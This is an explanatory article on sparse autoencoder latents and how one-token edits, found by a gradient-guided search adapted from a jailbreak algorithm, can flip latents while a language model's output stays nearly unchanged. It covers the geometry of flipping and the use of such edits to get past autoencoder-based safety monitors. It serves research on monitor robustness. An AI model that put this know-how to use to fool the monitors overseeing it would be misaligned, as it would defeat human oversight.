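# Small input changes that switch sparse autoencoder latents while a language model's output stays the same

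## What a sparse autoencoder latent is and what it means to flip one

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can name. Each part is a *latent*, a unit whose value is zero on nearly all text and above zero on some narrow kind of text. If a latent turns on mostly for legal citations, people label it "legal citations". Anyone can then run the model on a document and look at the active latents for a rough idea of what the model is representing. Experiments since 2024 have complicated this use of latents by showing that changing a single input token, roughly one word, can turn a chosen latent on or off while the model seems to process the text much as before.

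### From text to a prediction

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with that token's *embedding*, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use because it takes little compute to run, the list has 768 numbers.

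The embedding is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running vector at each token position. Each layer (GPT-2 small has twelve) computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls the residual stream the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. The attention part of each layer also moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so by the middle of the model the vector at the last word carries much information about the words before it, and changing a word near the start of a sentence can alter the latents at its end.

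After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for each vocabulary entry, then turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities are the *next-token distribution*, which is the model's output. To generate text, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats.

### The encoder, the decoder and the sparsity rule

An autoencoder works on the activations at one chosen place, often the residual stream after a particular layer. Call the vector there $h$. The encoder turns it into the list of latent values $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

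$$z = \phi(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Each latent has a row in the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ and a bias in $b_{enc}$. Its *pre-activation* is the dot product of that row with $h$, which is large when $h$ points in the row's direction, plus the bias. The sparsity rule $\phi$ then sets most pre-activations to zero. Each latent also has a column in the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$, which is a direction in the language model's activation space. The decoder multiplies each column by its latent's value, sums the results and adds its own bias to produce $\hat{h}$. Training pushes $\hat{h}$ toward $h$ while keeping the number of active latents low.

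There are many more latents than numbers in $h$. The GPT-2 small autoencoder that Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, examined has 24,576 latents for 768 numbers, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. The usual reason for the excess is a hypothesis with the name *superposition*. As *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) puts it, a layer may encode more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles to each other, which would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things. Only a handful of latents are on at once, fewer than 60 in the autoencoders that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, studied. (Many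 authors call these units "features". Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latents", because a learned unit may or may not match a real feature of the model.)

Three sparsity rules matter here. ReLU keeps every positive score and replaces negative ones with zero. On its own, this leaves too many latents on, so training adds a penalty on large values. TopK, the rule Gao and colleagues use, keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU uses a separate threshold for each latent, learned in training. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) defines the rule as setting scores below the threshold to zero and leaving scores above it unchanged. Four invented latents show how the rules can give different results for the same scores.

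| Latent | Pre-activation | ReLU | TopK (K = 2) | JumpReLU (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 (2.0) |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 (1.5) |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 (0.9) |
| 4 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0.5) |

Now suppose a small edit to the text raises latent 3 from 1.1 to 1.3 and leaves the other scores alone. Under ReLU and JumpReLU, no latent switches. Under TopK, latent 3 enters the top two and latent 2 drops out, although latent 2's score has not changed. This coupling is inconvenient in practice, so *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained a TopK autoencoder on GPT-4o and then replaced the TopK rule with a JumpReLU, using one shared threshold, to compute each latent independently of the others.

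### Where the labels come from, and what people do with them

A latent gets its verbal label after training, based on the texts that activate it. Paulo and colleagues ran their autoencoders over 10 million tokens, mostly web text, and collected passages that activated each latent. They gave 40 of these passages, each 32 tokens long with the activating tokens marked, to a second language model (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct) and asked it to describe the pattern. To test a description, they gave it to a scoring model with fresh passages and checked whether that model could pick out the ones that activate the latent. They estimated that writing the descriptions costs about $200 per million latents.

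Most people meet these labels on Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each latent. For many latents, the site's operators showed GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 the strongest activations and asked for an explanation. Users can vote on the result or add their own. One of the site's labelling methods, *np_max-act*, uses the 24 tokens around the point of maximum activation. A typical page has the label "documentation links and related topics" for a latent that is on for 0.006% of tokens. The page also lists output words the latent makes more likely, including "Introduction" and "Installation". In early 2026 the Neuronpedia blog announced pages for more than 64 million latents across ten of Google's Gemma 3 models, including latents from transcoders, a related kind of network.

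Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written only from a latent's top activations were concise and specific but failed to cover the rest of the texts on which the latent is on. Descriptions written from examples sampled evenly from weak to strong activations could be too broad to mean much. Neuronpedia's founders also warned, in *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, that maximum activating examples can mislead. A label based on a latent's strongest activations describes very little about its behaviour near zero, where it switches on or off. Gao and colleagues count a latent as *dead* if it has not turned on in 10 million tokens. They saw up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures, and 7% in their largest autoencoder with countermeasures.

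People use the labels to search for latents by meaning, to steer a model by strengthening or weakening a latent while it writes, and to build monitors that raise an alarm when worrying latents turn on. They also use them to explain a model's mistakes, and Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi show how that can go wrong. The researchers gave GPT-2 small 300 short sentences in which one person hands an object to another, and the model had to complete each sentence with the recipient's name. One latent was about 56 times more active on failures than on successes. Its Neuronpedia labels concern encryption and cryptographic keys, which is a fair description of the training text, but in these sentences the latent responded to the phrase "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that phrase. When the researchers switched the latent off inside the model, accuracy on those prompts went from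 6.7% to 4.4%, so the latent was associated with the failures but didn't cause them.

### The study by Li and colleagues

Monitoring raises a harder problem, because the person who writes the input may want the monitor to fail. *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the possibility that a user could craft a prompt whose latents look benign, and so get past a safety system that depends on them. The first version, released in May 2025, describes a search for short edits that change the latents of two open models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The paper was revised in January 2026 and appeared that March at EACL 2026, the European computational linguistics conference, as *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The versions differ in design, numerical results and claims. The 2025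 version says the edits work "without notably affecting the outputs of the base LLMs themselves", while the published abstract says they leave the model's activations nearly unchanged. The conclusion also became softer. The first version says latents may be ill-suited to monitoring, and the later one says they might be so "without further denoising or postprocessing". Later papers may repeat the newer wording, as *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) does in its one-sentence summary.

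### Flip, bounded change, unchanged output

A latent *flips* when it goes from on (above zero) to off (exactly zero), or from off to on. Li and colleagues write this as a distance between two inputs that is 1 if the latent's on/off state differs and 0 if it is the same. A fall from 3.1 to 0.2 is not a flip, because the latent is still on. A flip is also specific to a token position, since the autoencoder produces a separate set of latents at each one.

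In the first version of the study, Li and colleagues describe a Neuronpedia latent that turns on for words like "hurled", "fled" and "fell". It was active on a sentence about a man who, stabbed several times, "managed to grab a radio which he hurled against a post". When they replaced "several" with "Mesozoic", the latent's activation at the unchanged word "hurled" dropped to zero.

An overlap ratio measures changes to the whole set of active latents. It is the share of the k most active latents for one input that are also among the k most active for the other. If k = 50 and the two inputs have 40 of these latents in common, the ratio is 0.8.

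A *bounded change* is an edit with a limit on its size, which can be set in two ways, one of which is to count tokens. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other, so the Mesozoic edit has distance 1 if each of the two words is a single token. In the first version, Li and colleagues allowed one replaced token, or a suffix of one token (three in one of their settings). They justify counting tokens by assuming that edit distance roughly tracks difference in meaning. This holds for most edits but not all, since inserting the single token "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

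The other limit applies to the embeddings, the numbers that enter the model. The researcher adds a small vector $\delta$ to them and requires its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, to stay under some value $\epsilon$. For example, adding (0.03, 0.04) to a two-number embedding is a change of length 0.05. Such a change can be as small as one likes, whereas swapping a token replaces one entry of the embedding table with another. However, the altered embedding usually corresponds to no text that anyone could type.

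An *unchanged output* is harder to pin down. Strictly it means that the next-token distribution after the edit is the same as before, which almost never happens to the last decimal, so one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The common one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ before the edit and $Q(t)$ is its probability afterwards. The result is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens and the text so far were "The cat sat on the".

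| | mat | floor | sofa | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| After edit A | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| After edit B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| After edit C | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

For edit A the three terms are 0.0203, −0.0098 and −0.0095, and they add up to 0.001. Edit B is the instructive row. "Mat" is still the most likely token, so a model that always takes the top token would print the same word as before, yet the divergence is almost two hundred times that of edit A. Anyone who compares only the printed text would miss it. (The order of the two distributions matters a little; with B first, the figure is 0.20.)

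Researchers already use this measure for related purposes. Gao and colleagues replace $h$ with the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ and measure how much the predictions change, and Paulo and colleagues use the average KL divergence to measure the strength of an intervention on a latent. Comparing an edited text with the original is harder, because adding a token at the end also changes where the model predicts. The first version of Li and colleagues' study avoids this by adding the fixed phrase "The previous sentence is about" after both the original and the edited text.

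The prompts about keys fail the test. Replacing "the keys" with "the ball" is a tiny edit that turns the cryptography latent off, but it also moves GPT-2 small from a type of prompt it nearly always gets wrong to one it mostly gets right. Because the latent and the output changed together, this flip doesn't reflect badly on the autoencoder, though it would be troubling if the output had stayed the same.

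A latent can flip only if the activation $h$ changes, because the encoder is a fixed function of $h$. "Unchanged activations" can therefore only mean activations that changed by a small amount. The remaining questions are how small an input change can flip a latent and which latents flip first.

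## How far a latent is from switching on or off

A latent's pre-activation depends on the activation $h$ through one dot product, so simple geometry gives the distance $h$ has to move before the latent switches on or off. Latent $i$ has the pre-activation, or score, $a_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$, where $w_i$ is its encoder row and $b_i$ is its bias. The latent is on when its score exceeds a threshold $\theta_i$, which is zero under ReLU.

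### Latents with their own threshold

Add a small vector $\delta$ to $h$. The score changes by $w_i \cdot \delta$, which depends on the direction of $\delta$ as well as its length. A $\delta$ at right angles to $w_i$ leaves the score alone, however long it is. Among all vectors of one length, those that point straight along $w_i$ or straight against it move the score most, by $\|w_i\|\,\|\delta\|$. The score has to travel $|a_i - \theta_i|$ to reach the threshold, so the shortest change that gets it there has length

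$$\frac{|a_i - \theta_i|}{\|w_i\|}$$

For example, if a JumpReLU latent has a score of 2.3, a threshold of 2.0 and an encoder row of length 1.5, its score must fall by 0.3 to switch it off. Moving $h$ directly against the encoder row lowers the score by 1.5 per unit, so the distance is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. With a ReLU, the score would have to fall to zero, a distance of about 1.5.

The length of the row matters because scores have no fixed units. Multiplying the row, the bias and the threshold by ten and dividing the decoder column by ten would not change which activations turn the latent on or the vector it adds to the reconstruction. The gap between score and threshold would grow from 0.3 to 3, but the distance would still be 0.2 because the row would also be ten times longer.

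*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the set of activations for which a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is on as a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The formula gives the distance from $h$ to that boundary.

This is the distance for a push aimed exactly along the latent's encoder row. In Llama 3 8B the residual stream has 4,096 numbers, so a push in a random direction typically has about 1/64 of its length along any given row (64 is the square root of 4,096). A random push would therefore need a length of about 13 to do what an aimed push of 0.2 does. So a latent can be quite stable under random noise and still be easy to flip with a deliberately chosen change.

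The formula also applies to some autoencoders trained with a different rule. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, picks the highest scores across a batch of positions. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* trained autoencoders with BatchTopK, then switched to a single fixed threshold, between 0.74 and 0.79, so that a prompt's latents would not depend on the other prompts in the batch.

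### Latents that compete for K places

TopK has no fixed threshold. Let $i$ be the last latent kept and $j$ the best one left out. The gap between them, $a_i - a_j$, changes by $(w_i - w_j) \cdot \delta$, and the same argument as before gives the length of the shortest change that closes it:

$$\frac{a_i - a_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|}$$

If two latents have scores of 5.0 and 4.6 and their difference vector has length 0.8, the distance is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The most efficient change points opposite to $w_i - w_j$, which closes the gap faster than an equally large change opposite to $w_i$ alone. If the two rows point nearly the same way, almost any change moves both scores together, so the latents are hard to swap for a given gap. The latent with the next-highest score is therefore not always the easiest to swap in. A third latent with a score of 4.5 and a difference vector of length 1.25 would match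 the first latent's score after a change of only 0.4.

A latent ranked above Kth place is harder to switch off, because more than one lower latent has to overtake it. Suppose K = 3 and the scores are 9.0, 7.0, 5.0, 4.6 and 4.4. The latent at 5.0 switches off once one lower latent passes it, the latent at 7.0 once two have, and the latent at 9.0 once three have. The latent at rank $r$ switches off when $K - r + 1$ lower latents have overtaken it. A single $\delta$ has to let all of them pass, so it can't be shorter than the distance needed for the hardest one alone. Often the simplest way is to lower the latent's own score until it falls below the highest score outside the top K. For the latent at 7.0, that means a fall of 2.4 to reach 4.6. If its row has length 1.5 and the other scores stay the same, the distance is 1.6.

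In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Karl Li (2026; not the Li cited for the study of short text edits) uses that simplification to define a latent's margin as how far its own score must move, with every other score held fixed, before the selection changes. The margin is quick to compute for every latent, but it is a gap between scores that still has to be converted to a distance in $h$.

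There is also a floor at zero. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, point out that a TopK latent can be among the K highest and still be off, because a ReLU follows the selection and removes scores that aren't positive. As K grows, the Kth highest score is frequently negative. A kept latent can therefore switch off in two ways, by falling behind its rivals or by falling below zero, and its real distance is the shorter of the two. (The same study finds that rare latents often lie close to the cutoff.)

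Latents in trained autoencoders often score close to the cutoff. Karl Li measured public TopK autoencoders that keep 16 or 32 of 32,768 latents, built for Pythia, a family of small language models. At a typical position, the highest-scoring latent left out was 0.008 to 0.018 below the cutoff, depending on the autoencoder. The cutoff was 6% to 15% of the highest score at that position. He then set one latent to zero at one layer, recomputed the model's next layer, and checked which latents that layer's autoencoder kept. The set changed in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing the latent by a tenth instead changed the set in 19% to 25% of cases.

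These figures concern whether at least one of 32,768 latents flips, which is easy to achieve with so many candidates. Someone who wants to silence an alarm based on one particular latent needs to know how far that latent is from flipping, which these figures don't measure.

### Comparing the distance with the activation

Whether 0.2 is a small change depends on the length of $h$. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) reports that in Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, the residual stream at layer 10 has an average length of about 50 in ordinary 16-bit precision. The invented distances of 0.2 and 0.5 are 0.4% and 1% of that length. Under 4-bit compression, the paper reports a length of about 430, which would make 0.2 about 0.05%.

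These percentages give only a rough sense of scale, because I invented the latents. For a real latent, the percentage has to be based on the activation length at the same layer of the same model, because lengths vary a lot. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compared GPT-J, Pythia and Llama at five layers and found that the residual stream was 4.8 to 20.1 times as long in GPT-J and Pythia as in Llama. The length also grew with depth in all three models, by a factor of 8.8 in Llama. For this reason, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) states the size of every push as a fraction of the activation's length.

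Within one layer of one model, activations usually have similar lengths. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured these lengths at the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs in eight models. In the later layers, their standard deviation was never more than 15% of their average. But *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that lengths vary substantially more in Gemma models, and that in Llama and Qwen the first token of the prompt differs in length from the other tokens. The Gemma exception matters here because Li and colleagues ran much of their study on Gemma 2.

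Some autoencoders also rescale $h$ before encoding it. *Representational Simplicity* scales every activation to the same length, the square root of the number of dimensions, or about 28 for a model with 768 dimensions. A distance computed after this step must be converted back to the original scale before it can be compared with the model's own activations. Moving $h$ by 0.2 may also take a larger or smaller change to the input, since the layers in between can shrink or magnify a change.

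### Fading out and dropping out

Two latents can be equally far from flipping but behave very differently when they flip. In this example, one score falls steadily while the others stay fixed (the numbers are again invented).

| Score | Value under ReLU | Value under JumpReLU, threshold 2.0 | Value under TopK, best rival at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
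| 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU latent's value shrinks gradually and is already close to zero when the latent switches off, so a reader who tracks the value would see the decline before then. The JumpReLU latent drops from 2.0 to zero at its threshold, and the TopK latent drops from 1.5 to zero when the competing latent passes it.

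A JumpReLU latent drops abruptly to zero when it switches off, a side effect of fixing a problem with ReLU latents. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains the problem with a concept that is present in some activations and absent from others, where the two groups overlap along the encoder's direction. If the latent switches on at zero, it is on about half the time when the concept is absent. Raising the switching point fixes this, but a ReLU's value is the distance past its switching point, so the latent then understates the concept whenever it is present. JumpReLU sets the switching point without reducing the value, so a latent can be off up to a score of 2.0 and then output the full score, starting at 2.0. The code in *Jumping Ahead* stores the logarithm of each threshold, which keeps every threshold above zero, so a JumpReLU latent always drops from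 a positive value.

Karl Li found that when a latent entered or left the selection of a TopK autoencoder, its value typically moved 5.7 to 10.1 times as far as its score did. After he zeroed a latent at the earlier layer, the latents that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the next layer's latent values, averaged over the cases where the selection changed. In the same test on a pair of ReLU autoencoders, at least one latent crossed zero in 69% of cases, but the crossings accounted for only 5% of the change.

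A flip under an abrupt rule can overstate what happened inside the model. If the invented latent with score 2.3 has a decoder column of length 1, switching it off removes a vector of length 2.3 from the reconstruction, while $h$ moved by 0.2. Something like this happens in real autoencoders. When Karl Li wrote his predicted latent values back into Pythia-70M, the latents that entered and left changed the activation more than the model itself did.

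This affects how to read the results of Li and colleagues, who record only whether a latent is above zero. Their published version uses Llama 3 8B with TopK autoencoders and Gemma 2 with JumpReLU autoencoders, so every flip they count is a jump rather than a ReLU latent fading from 0.01 to zero. In some of these flips, the latent's score could still have barely crossed the cutoff. When the latent for words like "hurled" went to zero, its score may have collapsed or slipped just under the cutoff, and the zero alone doesn't show which. The published version also describes switching a latent on as raising its rank among all the latents. This description fits TopK, but under JumpReLU a latent can rise many places and stay off, because only its own threshold matters.

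### Why one change moves many scores

In a space with 768 dimensions, at most 768 directions can all be at right angles to one another. The GPT-2 small autoencoder with 24,576 latents has 32 times as many encoder rows as that, so many of the rows must overlap, and a push along one row also moves the score of every latent whose row overlaps with it. For the rows this is plain arithmetic. Superposition is the further claim that the language model's own features are packed in the same way. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write down what follows for anyone who tries to read a feature off the activation. If feature $i$ is present with strength $s_i$ along a direction $v_i$ of length 1, then reading along $v_j$ gives

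$$v_j \cdot h = s_j + \sum_{i \neq j} s_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference, the contribution of other features that point partly the same way. On ordinary text, few features are present at once, so the sum stays small. Someone who chooses the input can try to make the terms add up to a large sum.

Suppose a latent is off, with a score 0.15 below its threshold and an encoder row of length 1, and that a hundred unrelated features, at right angles to one another, each overlap with that row by 0.05. Changing the strength of each feature by 0.04 moves the score by only 0.002 per feature. If every change raises the score, the contributions add up to 0.2 and the latent turns on. With random signs they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.02.

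Overlap between feature directions adds indirect ways to turn on a latent. If every feature had a direction to itself, the only way to turn on a "legal citations" latent would be to put something like a legal citation into the activation. With overlap, a combination of unrelated features can also turn it on, and a meaningless word in the middle of a sentence might supply such a combination. Overlap does not shorten the distance in the formulas above, because they already assume the best possible direction. The hundred small changes form a vector of length 0.4, twice as long as the direct push that would raise the score equally.

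Overlap also makes the ideal sparse description of an activation less stable. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers the best sparse code for an activation under the penalty that standard ReLU autoencoders use. As the directions in use get closer together, the bound on how far that code can move for a small change in the activation grows without limit. An actual ReLU encoder's weights limit how far its output can move, which keeps it more stable but also prevents it from following the ideal code. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020) had already made a kind of margin a condition for robustness. It assumes a positive "encoder gap" on every input and checks this assumption on images of digits and everyday objects.

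### Evidence from toy models and image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argued more broadly that overlap is one reason tiny changes fool neural networks. Their toy model compresses 100 input features into 20 numbers and tries to rebuild the 100. It packs in more features when each one is rarer, so they controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often features appear. They then attacked each model with input changes a tenth as long as the average input. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, apart from a dip where features had settled into opposite pairs. When they built the attacks from the model's known directions, vulnerability and features per dimension correlated at about 0.99. Conversely, training the toy models on attacked inputs made them pack in fewer features.

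The evidence from a real network is weaker. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet18 image classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist pixel changes of various sizes. The more resistant the classifier, the better the autoencoder rebuilt its activations with a given number of latents, which they interpreted as a sign of less superposition. They could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they couldn't test whether it causes the vulnerability.

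They also counted active latents on clean and attacked images. A strong multi-step attack raised the count at the last layer from 126 to 351, while a weaker one-step attack left it at 128. A chart in an early version of the paper exaggerated these differences, and they corrected it in September 2025. These counts must come from their ReLU autoencoders, because their TopK ones keep at most 32 latents. Some of the extra latents may therefore be only weakly active.

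Stevinson and colleagues studied a case closer to the TopK formula. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so changing its answer from class $j$ to class $k$ means closing the gap between their scores. The best direction to push is $w_k - w_j$, as when two latents swap places. In small synthetic classifiers, the attacks found by an optimiser lay close to this predicted direction (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, so that no directions had to overlap, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In larger image classifiers, the pattern was strong when they forced the classes through a narrow layer and weak otherwise. They conclude that superposition is enough to create this kind of vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

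Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, asked why training against attacks makes the toy models represent fewer features. He gave 30 of the 100 features a large amplitude and 70 a small one. The models he trained on attacked inputs dropped exactly those 70 at every sparsity level he tried, even where ordinary training kept all 100. However, the set-up makes this result very likely. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, while I roughly estimate that an attack could have a length of about 1, several times what it needs to wipe out any weak feature. He also chose the sparsity levels because the effect appears consistently there. I'd take the result as an illustration of how robustness *could* reduce overlap.

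*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), compares these results with a contrary one. Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features from how evenly activation spreads over an autoencoder's latents, and found that this number can go up as a network becomes more robust. Shi, Li and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is unresolved how common or necessary this mechanism is in general deep networks.

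All of this work concerns toy models and image classifiers, and none of it tests the latents of a language model. The attacks also aim to make the network itself give a wrong answer, whereas the flips discussed here are interesting because the language model seems to behave as before. So I think overlap is a plausible reason why latents flip under unrelated edits, but direct evidence is still missing.

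The geometry assumes that one can push $h$ in any direction, but a person editing text can't. Each replacement token changes $h$ in one particular way, so the person has to find a token whose change points in the right direction.

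## How a search finds a single token that flips a latent

Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and Gemma 2 about 256,000. A ten-token headline therefore has about 1.3 million possible one-token replacements in Llama 3 and 2.6 million in Gemma 2. Running every edited headline through the model would take a lot of computation, so Li and colleagues use gradients to guess which replacements are worth trying.

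### The formal goals

Li and colleagues imagine a true mapping $f_c$ from texts to concepts that an autoencoder could be checked against. If the latents matched this mapping, texts with almost the same meaning would have almost the same latents, and texts about unrelated things would have different ones. An attacker can try to break either condition.

In an *untargeted* search, the attacker starts from a text $x_1$ with latent code $z_1$ and looks for an edited version $x_1'$ whose code $z_1'$ is as far from the original as possible:

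$$x_1' = \arg\max_{x \in N} \; d_z\big(z(x), z_1\big), \qquad N = \{\,x : d_x(x, x_1) \le \epsilon_x\,\}$$

Here $z(x)$ is the latent code of a text $x$, and $N$ is the set of texts the attacker may choose from. It contains every text whose edit distance $d_x$ from $x_1$ is at most $\epsilon_x$, which is one token in the published version.

In a *targeted* search, the attacker also picks a text $x_2$ on an unrelated subject and tries to bring the latents of the edited text close to those of $x_2$:

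$$x_1' = \arg\min_{x \in N} \; d_z\big(z(x), z(x_2)\big)$$

Li and colleagues derive this targeted goal from a broader one, finding any distant text whose latents resemble those of $x_1$, and they call the two equivalent. But the targeted goal is narrower because it fixes $x_2$ in advance and allows only one edit to $x_1$. If the targeted search fails, some other distant text might still share the latents of $x_1$.

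The distance $d_z$ between two codes depends on what the attacker wants to change. For the whole set of active latents, it is one minus the overlap ratio:

$$d_z(z_i, z_j) = 1 - \frac{|I_k(z_i) \cap I_k(z_j)|}{k}$$

$I_k(z)$ is the set of the k most active latents, where k is the number of latents active for $x_2$. The published version of the targeted search uses only pairs of texts whose overlap starts below 0.30 (0.35 for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B), so that the overlap has room to increase.

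For a single latent $t$, it is the on/off distance that defines a flip:

$$d_z(z_i, z_j) = \mathbb{1}\left[\,\mathbb{1}_{z_i^{(t)} > 0} \ne \mathbb{1}_{z_j^{(t)} > 0}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. With this distance, targeted and untargeted searches differ only in which latents the researchers choose to flip. In an untargeted search, they try to switch off the latents with the highest values on $x_1$, or switch on those with the lowest. In a targeted search, they pick latents that are strongly active on $x_2$ and off on $x_1$, or the reverse. The latent with the lowest value on $x_1$ may well be dead, but a latent that is active on $x_2$ cannot be. The published version uses five latents per task, and the first version used ten.

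For a text of n tokens, the published version runs n + 1 searches. Each of the first n can replace the token at a different position, and the last can append one token to the text. The autoencoder's input is the activation at the end of the fixed phrase that follows every text.

### Edit distance as a stand-in for meaning

Nobody has the true mapping $f_c$, so nobody can measure directly how much an edit changes the meaning. Li and colleagues therefore rely on edit distance and state the assumption behind it formally. They take $f_c$ to be *bi-Lipschitz*, which means that two constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ exist such that, for any two different texts $x$ and $x'$,

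$$L_1 \;\le\; \frac{d_c(f_c(x), f_c(x'))}{d_x(x, x')} \;\le\; L_2$$

where $d_c$ is the distance in meaning. Each edited token would then change the meaning by at least $L_1$ and at most $L_2$. Their reason is that small changes to a text typically shift its meaning slightly and gradually.

The headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" is one of the paper's example texts. Replacing "Below" with "Above" turns a profit warning into good news, while replacing "Sees" with "Expects" hardly changes the meaning. Both changes have an edit distance of 1, and the same two constants have to cover both, so $L_1$ must be close to zero and $L_2$ must be large.

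With constants that loose, the assumption rules out very little. There are finitely many texts of, say, up to 30 tokens, so some pair of constants fits all of them as long as no two mean exactly the same thing. The method requires $L_2$ to be small, so that changing one token can't change the meaning much. This holds for many edits, but not for changing "Below" to "Above".

A latent for disappointing earnings should turn off when "Below" becomes "Above", but the on/off distance would count this as a successful attack. The edits that Li and colleagues print don't seem to reverse the meaning in this way, since a word like "Mesozoic" in a sentence about a stabbing doesn't reverse anything. The edit limit alone doesn't rule out reversals, though, so one has to check separately whether the model's interpretation of the text changed.

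### From a gradient to a shortlist

The search is adapted from *greedy coordinate gradient*, an algorithm that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for finding strings of tokens that make chat models produce harmful text. The search needs access to the model's weights and a *loss*, a number that falls as the edited text gets closer to the goal.

Suppose the token at some position has the embedding $e_u$. Working backwards from the loss, through the autoencoder's encoder and the model's layers, gives a gradient $g$ at that embedding. The gradient has one entry for each number in the embedding, which tells how fast the loss would change if that number changed slightly. If another token with embedding $e_v$ took its place, the predicted change in the loss would be

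$$\Delta L \approx g \cdot (e_v - e_u)$$

In an invented example with two-number embeddings, the gradient $g$ is (0.5, −0.2) and the current token's embedding is (1, 0). Switching to a token with embedding (0, 2) changes the embedding by (−1, 2), so the predicted change in the loss is −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9, which makes that token a promising candidate. A token with embedding (2, −1) has a predicted change of +0.7 and is not worth trying. One backward pass through the model gives $g$, and one matrix multiplication then gives the predicted change for every token in the vocabulary.

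These predictions are rough. A gradient describes what happens for very small changes, and the jump from one token's embedding to another's isn't small. The layers in between can bend the effect in ways that a straight-line estimate misses. So the algorithm uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist, and then runs the model on actual edited texts:

1. Run the model on the current text, compute the loss, and work back to the gradient at the position open to change.
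2. Rank all tokens by predicted improvement and keep the best m.
3. Draw B replacements at random from this shortlist and run the model and the encoder on each edited text.
4. Keep the edited text that scores best and start the next round from it.

In its original use, the algorithm may change many positions, one per round. In the one-token setting, every round changes the same position, so the text never differs from the original by more than one token. Later rounds are still useful because the gradient at the new token differs from the gradient at the old one and gives a different shortlist.

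*Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) had used nearly the same procedure to find 12-token texts that strongly activate chosen neurons in a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The search also penalized text that a language model finds improbable, because searching for high activation alone produces gibberish. Li and colleagues include no such penalty in their goals. One suffix in their first version is "setImageBitmap", the name of a function for Android apps, attached to a sentence about philosophical scepticism.

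### Why the loss and the score are different measures

A gradient-based search needs a loss that responds to small changes, and neither of the two distances does. With k = 50, the overlap ratio changes only in steps of 0.02, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The on/off distance is constant until the latent flips. When a latent is off, its value also has zero gradient, because it stays at exactly zero while its score rises toward the cutoff.

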